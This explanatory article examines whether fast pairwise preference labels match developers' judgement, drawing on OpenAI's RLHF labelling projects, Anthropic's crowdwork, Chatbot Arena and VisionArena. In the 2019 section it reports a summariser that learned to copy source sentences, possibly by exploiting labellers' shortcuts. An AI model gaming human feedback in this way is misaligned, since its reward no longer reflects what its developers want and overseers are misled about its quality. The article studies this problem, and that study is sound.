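# Do quick human pairwise choices match developers' judgement? Preference labels as evaluation data

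## What a pairwise label is and how it is compared with developers' judgement

A pairwise label records which of two outputs for the same request a person preferred. Some labelling tasks also allow a tie. Companies and researchers collect these labels in large numbers to train and compare AI models. They do so because most requests, such as those for a cover letter, a web page or a fix to a program, have no answer key, but almost anyone can look at two attempts and pick one.

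Many pairwise labels are low-effort labels, meaning that the person decides in seconds, writes no reasons, follows no scoring guide and need not test either output. People usually defend them by saying that they agree with what developers would conclude after careful examination. Checking this claim requires specifying which developers it refers to and how to count agreement.

### From request to ranking

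*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public voting site of the same name. Suppose a user there asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, "code only, no explanation". The site draws two models, hides their names and shows their answers side by side. Output A computes the median correctly but surrounds the function with three paragraphs of commentary. Output B is bare, tidy code that returns the wrong result when the list has an even number of entries. The user clicks A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

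A single vote is weak evidence about two models, so the site pools votes. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 of them, from some 90,000 users, on more than 50 models. To turn the pile into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each AI model one strength score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

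Here a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance, a gap of 0.2 gives the stronger model 55%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. A program estimates the scores from the votes by searching for the values that make those votes most probable. Since only differences between scores matter, two models that were never compared directly can still be ranked against each other through opponents they share. Each score has a confidence interval, and a model's published rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own.

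### Two kinds of developer

A software developer writes code and judges code or coding tools. Given time, a software developer would run both median functions, see B fail and choose A. A model developer builds the AI system and defines what the labels should measure. If the label is meant to measure whether a model follows instructions about format, a model developer might well choose B, because A doesn't follow them.

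The statement that quick choices match developers' judgement contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that a hurried and perhaps unskilled person reaches the same verdict as a software developer with skill and time. Where that fails, the remedy is more skilled or more patient labellers. The second is that labellers judge with the same purpose as the model's developers. Even excellent programmers can fail to do this if nobody has told them what the label is for, in which case the remedy is better instructions. Visitors to a public voting site get no such instructions, so they supply their own criteria.

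Even skilled labellers can produce labels that don't measure what a developer wants to know. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses a collection of school texts in which teachers saw two passages and picked the one they thought students would find easier to understand. Teachers are surely qualified to judge this, but Brocai and Becker note that a teacher's opinion of how readable a text is differs from a measurement of how much students understood. A model developer who wanted that measurement but collected teachers' opinions would have the wrong labels, even though experts made them.

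The standard check on a quick choice is an expert re-label, in which a qualified person labels the same pair. The expert's label is usually better, but it is still an opinion, and another expert may disagree.

### Why evaluators ask for a choice and not a score

Evaluators could instead ask people to grade each output from 1 to 5. Chiang and colleagues decided against this because they saw no way to hold tens of thousands of strangers to one grading standard. One person may give a 3 to an output that another would give a 4, and asking people to choose between two outputs avoids this problem.

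An experiment by Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), reported in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, supports this. They gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each task, 100 subjects were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices for comparison. Direct choices contained fewer errors in all five tasks with a known answer. The error rate was 17% against 46% for distances between cities, and 6% against 18% for the areas of circles. In the other two tasks, the researchers could only count disagreements between subjects, and direct choices produced slightly fewer. Choosing was also faster than scoring in all seven tasks. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two items by first scoring each one in their heads. If they did,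 direct choices should be no more accurate than choices derived from scores.

Those subjects were ordinary online workers. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) is the closest test with experts. It had 15 specialists in Chinese painting judge 150 paintings by both rating and pairwise comparison. Five experts covered each of three genres. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as composition and brush technique, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs per genre on the same qualities. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and correlated it with the panel's consensus. The correlations ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for pairs and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings, a real but modest gain, with most of the two ranges overlapping. The experts also agreed more often on individual pairs. All five gave the same verdict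 on 42.4% of pairs when they compared them directly, against 28.7% when Zhao and colleagues derived the verdicts on those pairs from the ratings.

Two things limit what an evaluator of AI models can take from this. The consensus came from the same experts whose agreement it measured, so the figures show how consistent the panel was but leave open whether it was right. The pairs also took about 108 expert-hours, compared with about 7 for the ratings. Most of the difference comes from the number of pairs, but judging each one also took longer. Dividing the hours by the number of screens gives roughly 42 seconds for a pair and 34 for a single painting. These experts had a written guide to each quality and had to look for at least ten seconds before answering, so the speed that Shah and colleagues found may not hold when people judge carefully.

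Each choice also carries little information. Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) studied a different setting, tests of whether a classifier treats two groups of people equally. They calculated in *Comparative Separation* that evaluators need twice as many pairs as single labelled items for the same statistical power. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that the number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of models. Fifty models, for example, make 1,225 pairs.

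Pairwise comparison also doesn't help equally in every case. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that showing annotators two translations side by side raised their agreement when the translations came from the two best systems. For other pairs of systems, the result depended on the language. This is still encouraging for comparing leading AI models, where the differences are small and annotators using a 1-to-5 scale would give nearly everything a 4.

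### Counting agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two people, or two groups, give the same label. It depends heavily on how ties are counted. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI systems for emotional support, takes its benchmark for agreement between humans from the 2023 work on MT-Bench. That benchmark is about 0.63 when "tie" counts as a label, and about 0.81 on the pairs where neither person called a tie. Both figures come from the same people judging the same kind of material, so an agreement rate means little unless the rule on ties is reported with it.

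Chance inflates the rate as well. Two people who flip coins agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Suppose two people agree on 73% of pairs, with no ties. If each picks the left output about half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.46. If each picks the left output 80% of the time, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is only 0.16.

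Both measures compare individual labels, while leaderboard-level correlation measures how closely the ranking of models from one source of labels matches the ranking from another. A common version is Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine models make 36 pairs, so two rankings that order two of those pairs differently have a tau of 34/36 − 2/36, or 0.89. Another version, Spearman's correlation, uses the models' positions in the two rankings.

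### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

Suppose two people label the same pairs. Each picks the better output with probability q, and the mistakes of one are independent of the mistakes of the other. They agree when both are right, with probability q², and when both are wrong, with probability (1 − q)². The agreement rate A is therefore

A = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

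With A at 73%, q is about 0.84, so each person is more accurate than the raw agreement figure might suggest. The two disagree on more than a quarter of pairs because an error by just one of them produces a disagreement. If a third person of the same ability joins and the majority decides, the verdict is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), about 93%.

The model is useful but limited. Its equation has a second solution, because two people who are each *wrong* 84% of the time also agree on 73% of pairs. The agreement rate alone cannot rule this out, so one needs a known answer or developer judgement. The model also assumes that every pair has a better output, which is doubtful for two decent cover letters.

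The weakest assumption is that the two people's errors are independent. If both are swayed by the same neat formatting, they agree and are both wrong, and the formula overestimates their accuracy. There is some evidence of shared errors among AI models used as judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 of them against human reference answers on three sets of language-inference questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of questions on which all 32 missed the reference answer would have been far below one. The actual counts were 38, 8 and 4. A majority vote of all 32 beat the best single judge on only one of the three sets. Some questions may be harder than others, which would produce shared errors even without a shared bias. Either way, extra judges improve the majority vote less than the formula predicts. These numbers do not carry over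 to human voters, but people can also make the same mistake on a hard or misleading pair.

A person who disagrees with every other judge may also be the one who is wrong. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had AI models re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Where three judges from different companies all picked a winner, all three contradicted the human voter on 15.8% of pairs of answers. If their disagreements with the voters had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or the voters may have chosen badly, and with only one vote per pair, Han and Kim could not tell which. But when they added up the votes for each pair of models, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23, which suggests that a good part of the disagreement was noise in single votes.

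### The cost of random error

Random errors are mistakes that favour neither model. They average out over many labels, and the price is the number of labels it takes.

Let model A truly win 55% of its comparisons with model B. With n perfect labels, the 95% interval around the observed win rate reaches about 1.96 × √(0.25/n) in each direction. For an interval centred on 55% to stay clear of 50%, that reach must be no more than five percentage points, and n comes to about 384. Now let each label be right only 80% of the time. A then collects 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 53% of the labels. Its lead over an even split has shrunk from five points to three, and n rises to about 1,067. (A careful evaluator would collect more in both cases. With exactly 384 perfect labels, luck drags the observed rate below 55% about half the time, and the interval then takes in 50%. An 80% chance of detection needs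 about 785.)

In general, random error multiplies a model's measured lead by 2q − 1 and the number of labels needed by 1/(2q − 1)². When there are no ties and each side wins about half the time, the independent-error model makes kappa equal to (2q − 1)², so the number of labels needed is divided by kappa. With a kappa of 0.46, the 384 labels become about 835, which is manageable for a site that collects votes by the hundred thousand.

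### Why rankings can match while labels differ

By the same arithmetic, two sources can disagree on individual labels and still produce the same leaderboard. As long as q is above one half, random error shrinks every model's lead without reversing it, so with enough labels the ranking stays the same.

Brocai and Becker add a second reason, which concerns where the disagreements fall. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the label for a pair of nearly equal strength is close to a coin flip, and reversing it hardly affects the scores. Reversing one label changes the model's log-likelihood by the size of the gap between the two scores. People disagree mostly about close pairs, where mistakes have little effect. In a simulation, Brocai and Becker built judges that all agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where their errors fell. The ranking became worse as more of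 the errors fell on pairs far apart in quality. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that this is a problem for leaderboards when all the leading models are close in strength, because the close pairs are then the ones people want settled.

Search engine researchers have known for decades that sets of labels can disagree on many individual items and still produce similar rankings. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) cites a case from TREC, a long-running series of search competitions, in which a second set of people re-labelled documents as relevant or not. Kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.52, but the resulting rankings of search systems had a tau of 0.90. In 2026 Arena, the organisation that now runs Chatbot Arena, trained a model to predict votes and used the predictions to rank AI models released after the training data ended. The ranking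 correlated with the one from live votes at above 0.98, even though Arena says the votes contain genuine ambiguity because different users value different things.

Rankings do not always come out right. Han and Kim preregistered the expectation that they would, but their data did not support it. Their five AI judges had low agreement with the votes on single pairs, with a median kappa of 0.22, partly because the judges could declare ties and the votes in the sample contained none. On the ranking of nine models, two judges reached a tau of 0.89, two reached 0.67, and one reached 0.17. The two best judges had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30, close to the 0.20 and 0.22 of the two middle ones, so no one could have predicted from kappa alone how well each of these four would rank the models.

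### Systematic error

Systematic errors favour one side, and collecting more labels doesn't remove them. Suppose B is slightly better, so that A should win 48% of comparisons, but one vote in ten goes to A only because its answers are longer. A then wins 0.9 × 48% + 10%, or 53.2%. With 384 labels, the 95% confidence interval still includes 50%, and a cautious evaluator would call it a draw. With about 940, the interval excludes 50%, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that A is better, with growing confidence as more labels come in.

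Han and Kim's weakest judge behaved much like this. It scored Anthropic's models well above the level that voters gave them, and on 16 of 23 pairs of models it failed to settle on the voters' winner at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. The two best judges settled on the voters' winner with only 25 verdicts per pair on 22 of the 23 pairs. Han and Kim recommend putting effort into a small set of human labels that would expose a badly aligned judge, since more verdicts from the same judge do not correct the misalignment. They are clear that a vote does not prove correctness. Because they measured the judges against voters' preferences, they could not have detected a bias among the voters themselves.

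Evaluation sites can be designed to remove some biases. Position bias is a tendency to pick an output because of where it is shown. If the site shuffles the order, each model gains from this bias as often as it loses. The systematic error then becomes random, and the evaluator needs extra labels to average it out. A preference for long or attractively formatted answers is harder to deal with, because a model's answers keep those features wherever they appear on the screen.

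Reidsma and Carletta drew the same distinction in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* for data that people label to train machine-learning systems. These systems can tolerate labels of low reliability as long as the disagreements look like random noise. When the disagreements follow a pattern, the system learns that pattern too, and its test results look better than they should. Something similar can happen to a leaderboard. Arena's vote-predicting model learned from votes, so if voters favour length, the model is likely to favour it too, and a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings would not reveal the problem. Expert re-labels could reveal it if the experts do not share the voters' preference.

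## OpenAI's early labelling projects: paid labellers against the researchers

In two early projects, OpenAI researchers, who were also the models' developers, checked whether paid labellers' choices matched their own. They found a poor match in 2019 and a good one in 2020, after much more work on the labelling. Both projects used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's outputs and researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The finished model can therefore pick up and exaggerate any habit of the labellers.

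### 2019: labellers who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical detail. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Freelancers hired through the labelling company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The researchers gave them a few lines of written instructions and up to about 100 examples that the researchers had labelled themselves.

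The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of these four-way choices, where random picking would give 25%. In the main text, they report agreeing with the labellers on only 38% of choices for happy continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries. An appendix table instead gives 38% and 46% as the agreement among labellers, and 44% and 38% as the agreement between researchers and labellers. The two versions differ on which task had the lower agreement between researchers and labellers, but in both, that agreement was 14 to 23 points below the researchers' agreement with each other.

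The trained models' behaviour suggests a more specific cause for this gap than carelessness. After 60,000 labels, the summarising model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

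Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each of two sources. The copying model's summaries were accurate in 26 and 29 cases, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. On this explanation, the labellers followed the instructions, but the instructions left out something the researchers cared about.

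That doesn't explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The other explanation is that copying is very easy to check, so a labeller who looks mainly for copied sentences can work fast. Both explanations are inferences from the results. If the second is right, the model is an early case of a system learning to exploit errors in human judgement, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists among the disputed risks of the method.

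Scale's quality control was poorly suited to catching this. The company taught the task to a few trusted labellers, collected items on which several of them agreed, mixed these into the freelancers' work, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This screening favoured freelancers who agreed with the trusted labellers, so if the trusted labellers took a shortcut, it favoured others who took it too. Scale only sometimes checked labels against the researchers' own. The labels also went into a training run already under way, so the run might have used some of a poor worker's labels before Scale identified that worker.

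### 2020: training the labellers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix the mismatch between labellers' and researchers' judgements. They trained only on Reddit posts, cut the choice from four summaries to two and collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them. Their stated goal was summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labellers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves.

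The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers, discussed disagreements with them and drafted instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, brevity and matching the post's style. New labellers were paid to train on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers' choices.

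In the main work, a labeller first read two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. The labeller then compared the summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. Each labeller drew 10 to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the people involved. From time to time the researchers also labelled pairs and measured how well each labeller agreed with them. They ran a chat room, held office hours, sometimes discussed disagreements by video call, and fired the weakest performers.

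These labels took effort. The labellers had a guide and had to write an interpretation before choosing. Stiennon and colleagues report that the training data, about 65,000 comparisons, took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison. Their result is good evidence that trained labellers can stand in for researchers, but it offers little support for relying on votes given in seconds.

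Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs (± 2), while researchers agreed with each other on 73% (± 4). The margins are one standard error, so the four-point difference is smaller than its own uncertainty and does not show that the labellers did better than the researchers. Both figures cover only summaries from the model for which the researchers had labelled the most pairs, and they exclude pairs on which either person had no preference. Across the whole training set, the estimated agreement between labellers and researchers was 73% (± 3), ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

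### The two projects on one scale

Guessing gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two, so kappa is a fairer way to compare the projects than the raw rates:

| Who is compared | Options | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, researchers with each other | 4 | about 60% | 0.47 |
| 2019, researchers with labellers | 4 | 38% to 46% | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| 2020, researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
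| 2020, researchers with labellers | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |

The researchers were about as consistent with each other in both years, while the labellers rose from well below that level to about the same level. The comparison is rough, because the correction assumes that people pick every option equally often and dropping undecided pairs probably raised the 2020 figures. The researchers also changed many things at once, so the data cannot show whether the training, the instructions, the firings or the simpler question caused most of the improvement.

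Much of the remaining disagreement looks like random error. Labellers in 2020 agreed with each other on 72% of pairs. On pairs that enough of them had judged, taking the most common label from three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The independent-error model from the previous section predicts about 78%. Stiennon and colleagues also found that the reward model did not improve when they left out low-confidence labels or workers who agreed less, which is consistent with those labels being noisy but still informative. The independent-error model still cannot be used to detect errors that labellers and researchers share.

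Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time when working alone and about 95% of the time when they discussed the pairs. If developer judgement means a considered verdict, 73% is therefore a low benchmark. Some of the rise may be deference, since people who discuss a question can settle on an answer that isn't the better one.

Other pairs require labellers to weigh one fault against another. In one pair, the summaries were of a Reddit post by a user who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary conveyed her general problem but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try dresses on. The second was accurate but missed most of the story. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

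### Two larger projects in 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from the narrow task of summarising to general requests from OpenAI's customers, using a similar approach to build InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5). A separate group, which was not screened and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (± 1.3). These rates are close to the 77% from 2020, but they measure agreement between labellers, so they do not show how well either group matched the researchers.

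The InstructGPT project also shows that labelling instructions can differ from what researchers want. The researchers told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers cared about most. A labeller who followed the training instructions perfectly would therefore have given some labels that were wrong by the final standard.

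Anthropic chose to supervise its labellers less closely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected crowdworkers by the quality of their writing in conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. On about 320 pairs, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. With two options, that is a kappa of 0.26, close to the 2019 level.

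The reward model trained on such labels nevertheless agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, probably because training on well over 100,000 comparisons averages out much of the random error in single labels. Bai and colleagues also noticed that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken web links, a fault that averaging could not remove. The researchers had told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but had not expected them to do much fact-checking. Checking a link takes a few seconds, but a person who never clicks will tend to reward the answer that appears to have a source.

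### What later projects changed

Later teams often made agreement with the researchers part of their procedures. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of human judgements about the safety and helpfulness of AI answers, 70 full-time crowdworkers had to score at least 90% on a test based on the research team's answers. At first they judged harmlessness and ranked the answers in one sitting, but disagreement about harmlessness made a large part of the rankings unusable. After the team split the work into stages, agreement in its quality checks rose by about 15%. Over two months the agreement rate rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Some of this gain came from asking clearer questions, which Ziegler and colleagues had recommended after finding that even they could not label ambiguous tasks consistently.

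Screening has limits when the test is easy. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, required annotators to judge at least nine out of ten clearly different pairs correctly. The 16 people recruited this way still agreed on only 67% of the real pairs on average. Such a test excludes careless or confused people, but it cannot show how someone will choose between two decent answers.

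The most direct evidence here on how much labeller training adds is a small comparison in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024). Two groups judged the same 209 pairs of answers from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese language model. One group was made up of highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training, and the other of people hired from the general public. Each group could choose either answer or call them equal. The groups gave the same label on 70% of pairs and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group chose a winner and the other called the answers equal.

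Yan and colleagues also report 77% agreement and 6.5% opposite verdicts "when only considering" labels that named a winner. These figures would add up to 100% if both groups had named a winner on every pair counted, so the missing 16.5% may be pairs that one group called equal. If so, the groups chose the same winner on about 92% of the pairs where both chose one. That is encouraging for labels from the public, but the trained group were annotators, not the model's developers. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the groups had disagreed. It matched the trained group on 64% and the public on 44%, which suggests that the training made some difference, although GPT-4's verdicts aren't known to be right either.

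Some newer work uses crowdworkers to check an AI judge. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models safer without making them less helpful, compared an AI judge with three crowdworkers on 50 prompts. On helpfulness, the judge matched the majority 76% of the time, and kappa among the crowdworkers was 0.48. The crowd majority is now the standard for comparison, as the researchers' labels were in 2020, so it is more important to know what crowdworkers reward.

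### When labellers learn the researchers' mistakes

When researchers select and train labellers to agree with them, the agreement rate shows whether the training worked, but not whether the chosen outputs are better. Suppose the researchers pick the worse summary on 15 of 100 pairs because it is longer. A labeller who has learned this habit agrees with them on all 100 pairs but is right on only 85. Another labeller, who gets those 15 right but makes ten mistakes elsewhere, is right on 90 pairs but agrees with the researchers on only 75, and would fail a 90% agreement test.

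*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a project to train models to be both helpful and harmless. The researchers accepted a batch of labels only if their own checks of at least a tenth of it showed 90% agreement. They did not aim for 100%, partly because of the cost and partly because complete agreement could introduce their own biases.

Labellers who follow researchers' instructions well could score high on agreement with them and still help to cause a fault in the model. This may have happened with InstructGPT. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it did so because they had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, so the labellers rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to do the same.

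Labellers and researchers may also share a bias towards longer summaries. In 2020, labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and a separate group of people compared the results with the originals. They preferred the improved version 84% of the time overall, but only 76% when the edit had made it shorter. For the larger reward model, the rate fell from 83% to 63%. The shortening edits may have been less successful, but a preference for length would produce the same pattern. If the researchers shared that preference, their 77% agreement with labellers would not reveal it.

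When labellers disagree with researchers, the labellers may be right. In the 2020 project they again rated the first three sentences of news articles above the human-written summaries, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. This looked like the shortcut of 2019, so the researchers examined a sample of the judgements. In 20 of 143 cases, labellers had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. The human-written summary left out a key point in 13 of those 20 cases, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. These summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The labellers had noticed real defects in them, which also weakens the 2019 case against the labellers, at least for news. The researchers could establish this because the labellers had explained their ratings, which they don't do when they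 give low-effort labels.

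## Chatbot Arena and VisionArena: public votes against expert labels

The labellers in OpenAI's 2020 project had a written guide, training and researchers who checked their work. Visitors to Chatbot Arena have none of these, yet their votes produce one of the most widely cited rankings of AI models. The site's builders have checked the votes against careful relabelling by experts, first for text and then for questions about images. The experts in both checks were graduate students, standing in for careful judges in general, so neither check shows what professional software developers or the models' own developers would have chosen.

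### What a vote records

Chatbot Arena's voting page has four buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie, and one for "both are bad." Visitors choose among the first three by comparing the two answers with each other, but they choose "both are bad" by comparing the answers with whatever they consider good enough, and that standard can change.

Voters write their own prompts, so they may know better than any expert whether they wanted one line or a long explanation. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a wrong one. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most people voted after seeing one answer from each model.

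Since anyone can vote, the site needs ways to remove junk. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues tried a statistical test for spotting users whose votes don't fit the usual pattern for the models they saw. They hand-picked 25 users who had typed garbled text or sent "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, the test caught 13 of the bad voters and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site added a filter for anomalous voters in September 2025. It had already begun thinning out heavily repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and dropping conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name.

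New ways of collecting votes can bring new biases. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into two-model comparisons. The resulting votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Shuffling the positions keeps the first bias from helping any particular model but doesn't affect the second. Arena added a term for each bias to its ranking formula before it started counting these votes in May.

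Arena now reports more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on a leaderboard. For a model that wins about half its battles, 1,000 votes are enough to estimate the win rate to within about three percentage points. Telling closely matched models apart takes more votes, but a site of this size can collect them, so random error is not its main problem.

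### The 2024 check

Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, and either Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, or GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The 160 could be the total or the number for each opponent. The experts, graduate students at UC Berkeley, saw the prompts and answers without the models' names. Chiang and colleagues asked them to check the facts carefully, using a search engine or other outside sources. Each battle took them three to five minutes on average.

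| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Crowd and Expert 1 | Crowd and Expert 2 | Expert 1 and Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The independent-error model turns these agreement rates into estimates of accuracy. Assume that both experts are right with the same probability e. On the Llama-2-13B battles they agreed 89.8% of the time, which makes e about 95%. If a crowd vote is right with probability c, the crowd and an expert agree with probability

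ce + (1 − c)(1 − e).

Their average agreement was 75.3%, which makes c about 78%. On the GPT-3.5 battles, the same calculation gives about 87% for the crowd and 88% for the experts.

Experts look much more accurate than the public in the pairing with Llama-2-13B, but an ordinary vote looks about as good as an expert's in the pairing with GPT-3.5. The gap between crowd-expert and expert-expert agreement was about 14 percentage points in the first pairing and 1 point in the second, so neither falls within the 5 to 10 points that Chiang and colleagues report.

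Some of that difference may be luck. With 80 battles per pairing, the 95% interval around a 75% agreement rate extends more than nine points either way, and with 160 it extends nearly seven. The experts may also have differed in skill. Three agreement rates are enough to estimate each judge's accuracy. For Llama-2-13B, the estimates are 78% for the crowd and 90% and 99% for the two experts. For GPT-3.5, they are 87% for the crowd and 83% and 95% for the experts, which would put the crowd between them. These estimates assume that every battle has a better answer and that the judges make their mistakes independently.

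A more serious difficulty is that GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles. Against Llama-2-13B, Expert 1 preferred it in 89.4% of cases and the other expert in 86.9%. Someone who always picked GPT-4-Turbo would have agreed with them on nearly nine battles in ten, more often than the voters did. GPT-4-Turbo also received 81.2% of the public's wins against Llama-2-13B. With win rates this high, random votes in the same proportions as the public's and Expert 1's would agree about 75% of the time, and the actual rate was 72.8%. Against GPT-3.5, the public agreed with the experts more often than expected by chance, with kappas of roughly 0.2 and 0.4. These figures are approximate because they depend on how the researchers counted ties.

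The check is better evidence about rankings than about single votes. Voters and experts agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponent in both pairings, but the experts gave it a larger share of wins. Against GPT-3.5, it won 82.5% and 89.4% of the time according to the two experts, and 76.3% according to the public. Random error in the public votes would shrink the lead in this way. Because both pairings were so uneven, the check cannot show how well public votes separate models of nearly equal strength.

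### Overlooked errors and questions without a right answer

Chiang and colleagues attribute the disagreement between experts mainly to prompts with no single right answer. In one battle, a user pasted a multiple-choice question about the life cycle of plants. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama-2-13B gave the same option and explained it in two paragraphs. A student filling in a worksheet might prefer the short answer, while one revising for an exam might prefer the explanation, and an expert who doesn't know which student wrote the prompt has to guess.

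The paper attributes the crowd's lower agreement mainly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, but doesn't report how many disagreements came from each cause. The explanation is plausible because the experts had instructions to look things up, while the site's short rules told voters to pick the better answer and did not ask them to check facts. An expert and a voter with equal knowledge could easily disagree if only one of them looked up the facts.

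Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in criticising unpaid votes, gives an example from the site. A voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one over an answer that correctly said they hold different amounts. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has an area of 117. Surge AI attributes the vote to the winning answer's confident tone, but that is a guess about the voter's reasons.

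Errors that voters overlook add random noise to the votes if every model benefits from them equally. They bias the votes systematically when one model makes more errors than another but writes just as convincingly, because voters who don't check facts then choose it more often than they would if they did.

### VisionArena and the effect of ties

In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) repeated the check with votes from the same site on prompts that include an image, such as a request to explain a joke or read a diagram. Four PhD students labelled a sample of five English battles for each pair of models, which produced 516 expert labels. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model separately to the expert labels and the public votes, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.87. Random error in the experts' ranking probably explains part of the difference, since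 516 labels are few for ranking 17 models.

Three experts labelled 100 of the battles, so Chou and colleagues could also compare individual verdicts. The table shows their results beside those from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged answers to MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 two-part questions.

| Who is compared | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties |
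|---|---|---|
| VisionArena, users with experts | 72% | 56% |
| VisionArena, experts with each other | 77% | 59% |
| MT-Bench, labellers with each other, first part | 81% | 63% |
| MT-Bench, labellers with each other, second part | 82% | 67% |

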